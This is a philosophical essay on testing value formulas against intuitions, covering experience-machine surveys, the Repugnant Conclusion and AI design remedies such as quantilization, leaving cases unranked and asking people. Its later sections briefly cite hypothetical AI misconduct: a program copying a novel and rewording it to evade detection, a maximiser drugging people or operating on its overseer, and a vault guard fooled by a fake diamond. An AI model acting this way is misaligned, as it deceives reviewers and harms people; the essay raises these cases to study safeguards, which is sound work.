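In the 1974 version of Nozick's objection to hedonism, users plug in to the experience machine for two years at a time. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested that version on marketing and philosophy students. About 9% of the 84% who declined said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A hedonist can agree with them, since disappointment reduces pleasure. Nozick's 1989 version fixes this by connecting people for life and making them forget that they chose it, so recalculating the pleasure involved doesn't remove the mismatch between hedonism and the judgment of people who still decline.

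Many participants didn't accept the case as described. Weijers found that 34% of those who declined had rejected a stipulation, for example because they worried that the machine might break down, and that another 10% had imagined features it wasn't supposed to have. If these groups don't overlap, removing them leaves about 47 refusals for every 16 acceptances, so three-quarters of the remaining people still decline. This assumes everyone who accepted understood the case. The 10% is also debatable, because it includes people who found the machine unnatural, and the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for declining.

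To test the effect of the starting point, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. In the Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in sunglasses comes to your door on a Saturday morning, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave versions of this scenario to 72 American undergraduates, 24 per version.

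| What participants learned about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were rich artists in Monaco | 50% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13%, which makes the starting point seem to matter more than it did. Almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, and Nozick asked for a comparison with a life of average happiness, so the 54% is a fairer comparison with the 84% who wouldn't plug in. The 30-point gap suggests that the starting point matters, but the 54% comes from only 24 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

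De Brigard's results don't quite support his conclusion that status quo bias explains people's reaction to Nozick's machine. Someone who stays in the only life they have known may be attached to it, as the students were to their mugs, and attachment isn't necessarily an error. And when people know nothing about their real lives, leaving is a gamble, so their answers don't measure how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

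Weijers tried to weaken status quo bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half her life connected to the machine and had enjoyed herself most while in it. Even so, 45% chose reality for her. Weijers concluded that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism, a more cautious conclusion than de Brigard's. The scenario changed the person, her history and the source of her best experiences at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 84% to 45% came from weakening status quo bias.

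A nearly even split could mean that people disagree, or that many of them have no view and are guessing. Offering a third answer, such as that the options are equally good, would help separate these possibilities. Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, and over 90% chose the one in touch with reality. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, and they could choose reality without giving up any pleasure.

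Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is an everyday counterpart to the machine. He is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for personal gain. Hedonism ranks his life equal to an equally pleasant one in which the love and respect are real. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that such comparisons bring in morality, because the real life contributes more to the world. We can avoid that by supposing that his business does as much good in both lives, and avoid the freebie problem by making the real life slightly less pleasant. A survey would have to test whether most people still firmly prefer the real life for his sake. If they do, hedonism has a problem that doesn't depend on the machine.

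Reflection hasn't settled the question. In a study by Guido Löhr, philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the experience machine, and 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had failed to imagine the case as described, compared with 39% of laypeople. Familiarity with virtual worlds might change people's answers. De Brigard points to Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment. If this familiarity made the machine more attractive, it might be because people had learned something about virtual lives, or because they had come to value different things.

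According to Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, Nozick's objection relies on two claims: that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and that the best explanation is that they value reality for its own sake. They reject both, and the experiments give them good reason to say that the experience machine doesn't refute hedonism on its own. A weaker objection survives, because 45% of Weijers's participants chose reality over pleasure even in a scenario designed to reduce bias. If even some of them were expressing a settled view, a specification that counts only pleasure misstates what those people value.

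### From results to diagnoses

No single result is decisive, so a tester has to consider all the results together. The tests also can't show whether a case lies within a specification's intended scope, which depends on what the author said the specification was for. The experience machine currently fits the table's row for answers that split and shift. A firm judgment about the deceived businessman would move hedonism to one of the rows for a flaw.

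| Pattern of results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The disputed verdict disappears on recalculation or when the description is complete | Misapplied specification or underdescribed case |
| People stop objecting when the tester removes an incidental feature or reverses the starting point, and nobody finds an ordinary counterpart | Probably a misjudged case |
| Independent judges object firmly in every version, and the same fault produces a firm mismatch in an ordinary case | Flaw in the specification |
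| Judges waver over the bizarre case but object firmly to the ordinary counterpart | Flaw in the specification, with the bizarre case still unsettled |
| Most judges understand the case and still answer "no verdict" after reflection | Case the concept does not decide |
| Two groups understand the case and keep firm, opposite verdicts | Different values: the specification may be right for one group and flawed for the other |
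| Judges object firmly, but nobody finds an ordinary counterpart | Ambiguous: a flaw that appears only at extremes, or a mistake that everyone shares |
| Answers split and shift between versions, and judges had no third answer | Ambiguous: a close call, a biased judgment or a case the concept does not decide |
| Judges agree only after discussing the case together | Ambiguous: a corrected mistake or pressure to conform |

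## A long-disputed example: the Repugnant Conclusion

Survey respondents still disagree about the experience machine. Philosophers have disagreed for four decades about the Repugnant Conclusion, another old objection to the total-pleasure formula, although many on both sides admit that the conclusion sounds wrong. Defenders of the formula have attacked every premise of the refutation argument. They have also replied that every alternative to the formula has consequences just as bad.

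### Parfit's case

Derek Parfit described the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living.

Total pleasure implies this by simple multiplication. Suppose that everyone in world A has 100 units more pleasure than pain over a lifetime, and everyone in world Z has just 1. With ten billion people, A has a total of 1,000 billion units, so Z is better if it has more than 1,000 billion people. In general, if A has *n<sub>A</sub>* people with *h* units each and Z has *n<sub>Z</sub>* people with ε units each, Z is better exactly when

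$$n_Z > \frac{n_A\,h}{\varepsilon}.$$

However small ε is, a large enough population satisfies this, because the formula sets no limit on the number of minds.

One defence denies the scope premise. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues point out in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021) that a theory that implies the Repugnant Conclusion may never recommend anything repugnant in practice, because such a vast population may never be possible. As with other exemptions, this defence helps little if the formula governs a machine that could create huge numbers of minds.

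### Which lives people picture

Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that people imagine the lives in Z incorrectly. He thinks that everyone's life is at times not worth living, and that many people's lives are not worth living on the whole. Once we admit this, he says, the conclusion no longer seems repugnant. Jesper Ryberg similarly believes that a life worth living is "not much different from a normal privileged life".

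This defence concerns the derivation premise. If a reader pictures the people in Z as hungry and in pain, with lives worth −1 each, the total-pleasure formula also ranks that world far below A. The reader's judgment of the imagined world then matches the formula's ranking, and the critic has mistaken this match for a disagreement.

Some people do misread such cases. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants saw a happiness scale from −100 to +100, where 0 felt neither good nor bad. Of the 622 people recruited, 159 failed a question about what 0 meant, including 96 who thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded all 159, but found the same pattern of results when they included them.

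Nils Holtug replies to Tännsjö and Ryberg that his own life could be significantly worse than it is and still be worth living. Petersen also objects that Tännsjö relies on a controversial claim about how good privileged lives are. Even if the claim were true, it would make Z less repugnant only by making the total pleasure formula's implications for the actual world much more repugnant. If an ordinary privileged life is barely above zero, then a slightly worse life is below zero, and the formula implies that it would have been better, apart from effects on others, if most people who ever lived had never existed.

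### Whether the numbers mislead us

Another defence denies the reliability premise. John Broome (2004) and Huemer (2008), in *In defence of repugnance*, distrust intuitions about very large numbers, such as a trillion people, which nobody can picture. This is a version of the argument from unfamiliarity. Huemer adds that we are bad at adding up many small amounts, and that we may imagine ourselves living in each world and prefer to be in A.

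A critic can answer the point about large numbers by shrinking the case. Ranking by total pleasure puts 1,001 people with 1 unit each above ten people with 100 units each, and we can picture 1,001 people filling a concert hall. If people still prefer the ten excellent lives, the size of the numbers can't be the explanation. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom ran a similar experiment, in which most participants preferred one person at happiness level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. But level 1 meant "very sad", so ranking by total pleasure might well give the same result.

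Caviola and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants. In the one with the happiness scale, 461 people remained after exclusions, and 213 of them compared two happy worlds, one with 1,000 people at level 100 and the other with more people at a lower level. The researchers told them to assume that neither world was overpopulated or short of resources. Some had to answer quickly from intuition, while others had to think long and hard. They answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller, happier world was definitely better) to 7 (the larger world was definitely better), with 4 meaning that the two were equally good.

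| Larger world | Its total happiness, compared with the smaller world's | Average answer, intuition | Average answer, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

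People accepted a small loss of happiness in exchange for a larger population but tended to reject a large loss. Those told to reflect gave answers closer to what ranking worlds by total pleasure would give, yet on average they still preferred the smaller world whenever the larger one had a happiness level of 50. Because the two groups contained different people, the experiment doesn't show how many would change their minds after reflection.

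Broome and Huemer could point to the last three rows, where the larger population grows ten-thousandfold and the answers hardly change. But people already preferred the smaller world when the larger one had only 100,000 inhabitants, about as many as a modest city. Participants who compared unhappy worlds were also more sensitive to size. They chose between 1,000 people at −100 and a larger population at −50. As that population grew from 100,000 to a billion, their answers moved towards the world with less total suffering, by 0.7 points under intuition and one point under reflection. So people can take account of a billion people when those people are suffering, and they may not think that moderately happy lives add much value.

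Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the preference either. In another experiment, 427 participants compared 4,000 people at happiness level 60 with 6,000 at level 40, and made the same comparison with millions and billions. The totals are equal, but on average participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier population. Only about a third could correctly calculate either total for the smallest pair, which supports Huemer's doubts about our ability to add. But the pattern was the same among those who answered every question about averages and totals correctly.

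A different result does support distrust of judgments about vast populations. Participants compared two equally happy worlds, one with ten times as many people as the other. They preferred the larger world when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people, but the smaller one when it was between one billion and ten billion. Their preference reversed in the same way when everyone's life was neutral. Some mentioned overcrowding in their comments, although the case excluded it. A critic should therefore use small populations, where this worry is less likely to affect the answer.

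None of these experiments included a world where welfare was close to zero. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably prefer a small population at level 100 to an enormous one at level 1, as Parfit supposed, but they are predicting this from their results at level 50.

### Whether we know enough about barely good lives

Cowie's *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?* (2017) raises a more general objection. Cowie argues that we can't learn anything interesting from the case without a clear enough idea of what life in Z is like, and that we don't have one.

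Cowie starts with a test from Partha Dasgupta and Clark Wolf, who ask how good a life would have to be for it to be all right to create a child, considering only the child's welfare. Both believe the life would have to be quite good, so Z would be a fairly pleasant place. Cowie replies that someone could just as reasonably apply the test and approve of creating a child who will live on less than three dollars a day, as billions of people have. The test therefore allows a wide range of answers, and Z looks repugnant at the bottom of that range but not at the top.

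Some critics would say that the quality of life in Z doesn't matter, because they object to trading quality for quantity. Cowie answers by imagining a world with many fewer people than A and much better lives, so that A compares with it as Z compares with A. The trade is just as large, but he doesn't find it repugnant to prefer A to that world. He concludes that the low quality of life in Z must contribute to the reaction.

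The survey results make this less convincing. On the researchers' scale, 100 is the best bliss imaginable, so a life at level 50 is well above barely worth living, and people still tended to prefer the smaller world. But their preference was mild, and it may not be the reaction Parfit's readers have to Z.

The critic of total pleasure can also avoid the phrase "barely worth living", which causes most of the difficulty Cowie raises. The formula requires only that a life contain slightly more pleasure than pain, so the critic can describe someone who feels faint contentment in every waking hour and nothing better or worse. We have a fairly clear idea of that life, and total pleasure ranks enough such lives above A.

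Broome's own defence concerns the competence premise. He thinks the boundary between good and bad lives is vague. Suppose the boundary lies anywhere from 0 to 10 units, depending on which admissible reading we use, and a population's value on each reading is the sum of how far its members' lives are above or below that boundary. A life with 1 unit is then good on some readings and bad on others, so it is indeterminate whether a vast population of such lives is better than A. But a life with 11 units is good on every reading, and 1,000 billion such lives are better than A on every reading.

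| Where the reading places the boundary | Ten billion people with 100 units | 1,000 billion people with 1 unit | 1,000 billion people with 11 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion | 11,000 billion |
| 10 | 900 billion | −9,000 billion | 1,000 billion |

With a few more people, the world in the third column would be better than A on the first reading and much worse on the second. Broome holds that the conclusion is no longer repugnant if the lives in it are ones we can definitely call good. Cowie asks how Broome can be confident that the vague region extends that high. If it ended at 2 units, a vast population with 3 units each would be determinately better than A, and those lives might still seem very poor.

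Parfit also turned to indeterminacy late in his career. He proposed that two populations whose lives differ greatly in quality are often only imprecisely comparable, so neither has to be at least as good as the other. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo argues that this solution has objectionable implications of its own.

### When every alternative has a bad consequence

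Suppose that the critic overcomes all these objections. A defender can still ask what we should put in the formula's place. The trouble starts with a short argument from A to Z, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*. With numbers added, it goes like this:

1. Start with A, ten billion people at 100. Add ten billion people at 10, who live far away and affect nobody. Adding worthwhile lives doesn't seem to make the world worse.
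2. Compare the result with twenty billion people who are all at 56. The average is slightly higher than before (56 instead of 55), and everyone is equal, so this world seems better.
3. Twenty billion people at 56 must then be better than A.
4. Repeat these steps, using additional lives closer and closer to zero, until you reach Z.

Anyone who wants to avoid Z has to reject a step, deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, or say that some of these worlds aren't comparable. Gustaf Arrhenius proved more general results of this kind, called impossibility theorems. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) summarises such proofs as showing that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion means giving up at least one highly plausible principle about populations.

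We can't tell from surveys which principle to give up. Caviola and colleagues asked whether a world of 1,000 people at level 100 would be better or worse with another 1,000 at level 10 who live too far away ever to meet them. On average, people preferred the world without the extra lives, which contradicts the first step. But when asked in general terms, participants said it would be good for new people to exist if they would be happy, even if less happy than average. In a separate experiment, people also thought that adding one very happy person improved the world. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the research for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in this result because he expected people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

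A designer might try to fix the total-pleasure formula by subtracting 10 from the value of every life. Lives at 1 then count as −9 each, so no number of them can outweigh A. But under the new formula, adding 100 people at +5 scores −500, while adding ten people at −30 scores −400. The formula therefore ranks creating ten miserable people above creating a hundred mildly happy ones. Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

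Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, also avoids Parfit's original case, but most philosophers reject it for other reasons. For example, if 1,000 people have a welfare level of −100, it counts creating another 1,000 at −90 as an improvement because the average rises to −95, even though this only adds people in agony. Participants in the same series of experiments also tended to favour this addition, although they said in general that such additions would be bad.

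Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson argued in *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021) that the average view doesn't even escape the original problem. Parfit compared whole populations, but we can also compare additions to a population that nobody can change, such as everyone who has already died. Suppose 100 billion people lived in the past, with an average welfare of −20, and we can add either ten billion excellent lives or a much larger number of barely good ones.

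| Lives added | New average |
|---|---|
| 10 billion at 100 | −9.1 |
| 110 billion at 1 | −9.0 |

Average utilitarianism ranks the barely good lives higher. Ranking by total pleasure would give the same result only if there were more than 1,000 billion of them, so the average view is the more repugnant of the two in this example. Its defenders can object that the example depends on a miserable past. If past people had averaged more than 1, adding lives at 1 would lower the average, so the problem would not arise. But Parfit's case also depends on stipulated populations that nobody expects to see.

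Huemer concludes that every theory designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has even more counterintuitive consequences, so our intuition against the conclusion is among those we have most reason to revise. Like Weatherson, he lets the merits of a whole theory outweigh a judgment about one case. His argument is stronger than Weatherson's appeal to simplicity because it weighs the intuition against other intuitions. But it depends on judging the alternatives to be worse, and people may reasonably find the Repugnant Conclusion harder to accept than the claim that some extra happy lives add no value.

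Even if all exact rankings have bad consequences, it doesn't follow that total pleasure is the right one. The impossibility theorems show that some plausible judgments can't all be true together, but not which one is false. If some of the worlds in the argument from A to Z can't be compared with each other, the mistake may be to demand a complete ranking, in which case ranking worlds by total pleasure is also a mistake.

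### The joint statement

In 2021 Zuber and 28 other philosophers, economists and demographers published a short statement in the journal *Utilitas*. They agreed that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They did not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they did not say that avoiding the conclusion had no value.

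The signatories disagreed about why. Their statement lists five lines of argument: our intuitions about the case are unreliable, the impossibility theorems support the conclusion, it has no repugnant consequences in practice, the idea of a life worth living may be ill-defined, and Z may not be worse for anyone if its inhabitants would otherwise not exist. Every signatory accepts at least one of these, and some reject one or more of the others. Their agreement is therefore weak support for any particular argument, but somewhat better support for the shared claim, which needs only one of the five to succeed. If the arguments were independent and each had a 30% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 83%. They aren't independent, though, since several rely on the same doubts about what life in Z is like.

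When Spears (2021) announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader agreed with every claim in it but called publishing it "odd and inappropriate". Others complained that it contained little new argument and relied on the reputation of its authors. Nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent researchers might have signed the opposite statement. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other disciplines. His critics are right that 29 signatures don't measure opinion among philosophers. But the statement only has to show that informed people can find the conclusion acceptable or unimportant, and a list of informed people who do is reasonable evidence of that.

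The signatories also counter Parfit's earlier view by quoting a paper of his published in 2017, in which he called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. They admit that he might never have agreed with their other claims.

### Why a common reaction may not decide the matter

Even if further surveys find the same reaction to Z in every country and with every wording, the reaction could be a mistake that everyone shares. People might react this way because they value quality above quantity, or because they can't feel the difference between a million people and a trillion. Researchers might be able to distinguish these explanations by using smaller populations and describing the lives more fully.

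A critic should also check what else a designer must accept in order to respect the judgment. In the case of the nurse who hides medicine in a resident's tea, a designer can give weight to the resident's refusal without accepting that misery improves the world. The size of the penalty for overriding the refusal is hard to choose, but no one has proved that every choice will violate some other firm judgment. The judgment about the nurse can therefore count against total pleasure and in favour of a formula that includes refusals.

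If the reaction to Z is reliable, total pleasure is wrong about at least one case, even if every alternative is also bad. But the reaction gives little guidance about what to use instead. If a designer replaced total pleasure with average pleasure because of Parfit's case, the machine would rate a world of a thousand people in agony as improved by creating a thousand more who suffered slightly less.

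## What follows when a specification decides a case that people's concepts leave open

Broome and, in his later work, Parfit thought that people's concepts leave some comparisons between populations open. If they are right about a case, a critic can't use it to refute total pleasure as a specification of value, because the formula can't contradict a judgment that nobody has. But a machine that maximises the formula will act on its ranking of the populations, and people may have good reason to object to that.

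### A fault without a contradiction

Suppose the leaky computer has gone through twenty rounds of splitting, and the formula's author has added a rule that counts each strand as one mind. An hour at intensity 5 is then worth more than 5.2 million units in the computer and 5 million units for everyone in a city of a million people. If there is only enough electricity for one of them, the computer gets it under the formula. If the author had counted the whole computer as one mind, powering it instead of the city would give up 5 million units to gain 5.

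A critic can argue that the formula is at fault even if the ordinary concept of a mind doesn't say which count is right:

1. People's concept of a better outcome gives no verdict on the case.
2. The specification scores the case very highly.
3. A system that maximises the specification would therefore bring it about.
4. Nothing that people value licenses this.
5. So the specification is at fault, although it contradicts no judgment.

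Some comparisons involving the computer come out the same on every admissible count. A critic who claims that people's concept leaves the case open therefore has to specify the comparison, by saying what the machine would give up to run the computer, and check that the readings disagree about that exchange.

The high score depends on how the author's rule counts minds. If the rule counted the whole computer as one mind, a maximiser would have little reason to build it. But no single count is cautious about both pleasure and pain. If the computer felt pain at intensity 5 instead of pleasure, counting it as one mind would subtract only 5 units for an hour of its pain. The maximiser would then run the computer to give somebody else 6 units of pleasure, even though more than a million minds might be suffering.

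Whether the system would build the computer also depends on how it chooses. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes an alternative to maximising called quantilization, in which a system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions. Suppose it has 10,000 plans, and the ten with the highest scores all involve half-split computers. A maximiser is certain to choose one of those ten, while a quantilizer picks from the best hundred and so has only a 10% chance of choosing one. The difficulty is deciding which plans to include, so that one drawn at random from all 10,000 is safe and one drawn from the top 1% still does the job.

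The claim that nothing justifies the outcome is the easiest to dispute, because people often choose between options that their values don't rank. Someone torn between two careers may take either, and nobody thinks she needs further justification. But she is choosing for herself, understands both options, and can usually change her mind later. The machine would be cutting off a city's electricity because of a counting rule that one person wrote. Most people would probably object, even if they had no opinion about how many minds a leaky computer has.

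That objection is itself a judgment about something ordinary, namely risking what other people need on a question that nobody has settled. If surveys confirmed that people hold this judgment firmly, the critic would have an ordinary refutation of total pleasure as a rule for choosing actions, but not as a ranking of worlds.

### Why somebody may have to decide

A defender can reply that somebody has to decide such cases. If half-split computers already exist, their owner must either run them or switch them off, and leaving them as they are is also a choice. Any exact rule will also decide some cases that people's existing judgments don't, since people want exact rules partly to settle those cases. Lewis preferred a theory of causation that left the hard cases undecided, but he never had to act on it.

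This reply works for cases that arise on their own, such as the disputes that parties bring to court and a judge has to rule on. A maximiser doesn't have to build half-split computers, but it will seek out open cases like these if an arbitrary rule gives them high scores.

Even when a case has to be decided, there is still the question of who should decide it and when. A judge who extends a rule to a new case has heard the details and gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. Someone writing a formula may choose a counting rule before anyone has thought about leaky computers, and may regard it as a technical detail. Deciding an open case is not always a fault in a specification, but it is one if the system could have avoided the case, or if the people affected cannot revise the decision before it does serious harm.

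### Describing, ranking and maximising

How much an arbitrary ruling matters depends on what people use the specification for. An economist who uses total pleasure to summarise how well people lived in the nineteenth century can adopt any rule for half-split computers without changing her results, because there weren't any then.

A charity might use the same formula to rank a thousand proposals for its trustees to review. If a half-split computer ranked first, the trustees could ask why, find the counting rule and reject the proposal. But the ruling could still do some harm if an automated search wrote the proposals and the trustees read only the top twenty. They might see twenty versions of the computer and never reach the pain clinic in twenty-first place.

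Review also works only if reviewers can tell what they are approving. Taylor and colleagues point out that this is hard even for a reviewer more intelligent than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a program that is supposed to write an original novel could copy an old one and reword it just enough to defeat a text search.

If a machine maximises the formula without review, nobody can reject the computer before the machine builds it. A ruling that makes no difference to the economist can therefore disqualify the formula as the machine's goal. The author should say which use the formula is for, and anyone who adapts it for another should check the rulings again.

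Designers can stop a system from acting on an arbitrary ruling by leaving the case unranked, scoring it by its least favourable reading, asking people, or restricting the system to familiar cases.

### Leaving the case unranked

A specification can rank one option above another only when every admissible reading agrees, and otherwise leave them unranked. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* defends a similar rule for people who can't settle on a single set of probabilities. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution they consider reasonable. If neither strategy is better and their expected values aren't equal under every distribution, the two are incomparable. The article rejects averaging the distributions into one because that would bring back the arbitrary precision the rule is meant to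 avoid.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* offers a more general reason not to give a machine a single exact objective. Most learning systems pursue one score, which causes trouble when there are several goals that nobody can reduce to one another. Eckersley traces impossibility theorems in ethics to the same source. If no complete ranking of populations can satisfy every plausible principle about them, leaving some unranked at least avoids the false claim that one can.

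The drawback is that the specification may leave many pairs of lives unranked. With the two weightings of pleasure and meaning, about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs go unranked if the two scores are uncorrelated. If there are instead ten independent goods and no agreement about their weights, one life is better than another on every reading only if it scores higher on all ten, which happens in one random pair out of 512.

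A machine could also leave someone worse off through a series of permissible steps. Since (100, 0) is incomparable with both (41, 50) and (40, 50), the machine may move a woman from (41, 50) to (100, 0), and then to (40, 50). She now has less pleasure than at the start and no more meaning, so she is worse off on both readings. The designer could forbid the machine to choose anything worse than an option it has already passed up, but the machine would then have to keep a record of those options.

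### Scoring by the least favourable reading

Another remedy gives every option a score, but uses the lowest score that any admissible reading assigns to it:

$$W(A)=\min_{r\in R}V_r(A).$$

The life (100, 0) scores 70 on the reading that gives more weight to pleasure and 30 on the reading that gives more weight to meaning. The life (40, 50) scores 43 and 47. Their worst scores are 30 and 43, so this rule ranks (40, 50) higher.

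A commenter under Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* suggested applying the rule to whole moral theories by adjusting their scores until they roughly agree about familiar cases, then choosing the strategy with the highest worst score. The commenter said this guarantees we won't end up anywhere worse than the familiar world. To see why, suppose we can always stay with an ordinary life of (50, 50), which scores 50 on both readings. The rule will choose another life only if its worst score is at least 50, so the new life can't score below the old one on either reading. The guarantee fails if we have left out the reading that matters.

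The rule is also cautious about the leaky computer, counting it as one mind when it feels pleasure and as more than a million when it feels pain.

However, the rule needs a common scale for the readings. Suppose we double every score on the reading that favours meaning. That reading still ranks every pair of lives in the same order, but its scores for (100, 0) and (40, 50) are now 60 and 94. The two lives' worst scores become 60 and 43, so the rule now ranks the life of pure pleasure higher.

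Adjusting the readings to agree about familiar cases doesn't fully solve this, because the verdict on an unfamiliar case can depend on which familiar cases we choose. The original scales agree that (0, 0) is worth 0 and (10, 10) is worth 10. We could instead make them agree about (0, 0) and a cheerful but rather aimless life of (10, 2), which scores 7.6 on one reading and 4.4 on the other. To match them, we would multiply the scores on the reading that favours meaning by about 1.73. The life of pure pleasure would then win by 52 to 43, although it loses on the original scales.

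The rule can also make a system too cautious to act. Suppose we add a reading that counts only pleasure and another that counts only meaning. A life's worst score is now the lower of its two numbers, so (50, 50) ranks above (1000, 49). With dozens of goods and a reading for each, almost any large project will reduce at least one good, so the system may do nothing.

In other cases the same pessimism leads to drastic action. If the leaky computer is in pain, the loss on the least favourable reading is more than 5.2 million units an hour. The machine would close a hospital that gives its patients 5,000 units an hour if that were the only way to switch the computer off, even if every other reading counted the computer as a single mind. The rule therefore gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which readings are admissible.

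### Asking people

Taylor and colleagues call the problem of detecting such cases inductive ambiguity identification. They illustrate it with a parable about an army program that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the program had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The designers would have wanted it to detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and to query them about which distinction they meant.

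Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its evidence and answers only when they all agree. When it sees a bright picture of an American tank, the hypothesis about tanks and the hypothesis about brightness disagree, so it asks a person. This is much like leaving a case unranked until someone supplies an answer.

In simple settings, the learner needs only a limited number of answers. Suppose it starts with the nine readings of a good life that give pleasure a weight from 0.1 to 0.9. It poses a question only when the remaining readings disagree, so each answer rules out at least one, and it needs at most eight answers. But the correct reading has to be among the nine. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that a version designed to work when every hypothesis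 is wrong may need an enormous number of answers.

The method also assumes that the person asked has an answer. If people truthfully say that neither (100, 0) nor (40, 50) is better, their reply eliminates nothing, and the limit of eight questions no longer holds. If they have to choose, the machine will draw conclusions from what may have been a guess. Suppose only the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 remain, and somebody picks (40, 50) more or less at random. The machine then discards the reading that gives pleasure more weight. From then on it will rank a life of (0, 100), with no pleasure at all, above a life of (80, 60), by 70 points to 66. On the discarded reading, (80, 60) would have won by 74 to 30. It would be safer to treat the answer as settling only that one choice, but the machine would then have to ask much more often.

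Stuart Armstrong's idea of model splintering applies to cases like this. A goal splinters when a system adopts a more detailed model of the world and the goal could extend to the new model in several ways. For instance, a machine might at first count minds by counting brains, then learn about computers with leaky strands. Armstrong proposes that the system should then become more conservative or ask people. But he distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't yet expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves underdefined. More feedback can supply the missing detail only for the first kind, so the system also needs a way to resolve the ambiguity in the second.

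Systems still have trouble detecting that a case is open. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested in 2026 could miss open questions, so a system that relied on them might never ask people about those questions. Biyani and Dvijotham's software checker, from the same year, treated some cases as open when they weren't, so a system like it would keep asking people about them.

Taylor and colleagues also consider making consultation the whole goal, so that the system does what a trusted person would have done, "given some time to think about it". The designer would not need to write down an exact account of people's values, but would have to state the goal carefully, because otherwise the system might perform brain surgery on the trusted person to find out what they would have done.

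### Keeping to familiar cases

A designer can also keep the system away from open cases. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often set the variables its objective omits to extreme values. They therefore suggest giving systems "conservative concepts", which exclude highly unusual examples.

Suppose a system has seen scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and has to make a screwdriver. If it learns the simplest concept that separates the two groups, it may make a tiny one, because that takes few resources and technically counts. If it learns the narrowest concept, it will accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen, so it can't make a new one. The designer wants something in between. Taylor and colleagues suggest, among other options, including only the objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers, which again means finding where the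 plausible hypotheses agree.

Training the system on more odd examples may not be enough, because people find them hard to label correctly and a system trained on many of them can still fail on new ones. Taylor and colleagues say it isn't entirely clear what would count as a reasonable conservative concept.

Even a good conservative concept may not prevent ordinary flaws. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a system that tries to produce smiles and, if unrestricted, might make tiny molecular smiley faces. If it had to produce normal smiles by normal means, it might still give people heroin, since heroin already exists. Arbital considers this closer to what the designers wanted, but not a solution. A total-pleasure machine that could use only existing drugs wouldn't build half-split computers, but it might still give drugs to patients who had refused them.

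The restriction also rules out good things that are new. In 1790, a system that had to prevent disease by familiar means could not have recommended Jenner's smallpox vaccine. The world may also change without the system causing it. Another commenter under Alexander's post argued that anyone who proposes a morality should also describe the worlds in which it works and provide "a way to make sure we stay within those bounds". That would be hard for a designer who doesn't control what other people build.

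Still, the restriction can save a lot of work. Armstrong points out that we needn't settle how to treat a race of willing slaves if we never encounter or create one. The same is true of half-split computers, as long as nobody has a good reason to build them.

### Building counterexamples on clear questions

Researchers can also avoid open cases when they look for counterexamples. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a thief could replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the video would look just as good. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses the prediction model's latent knowledge to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

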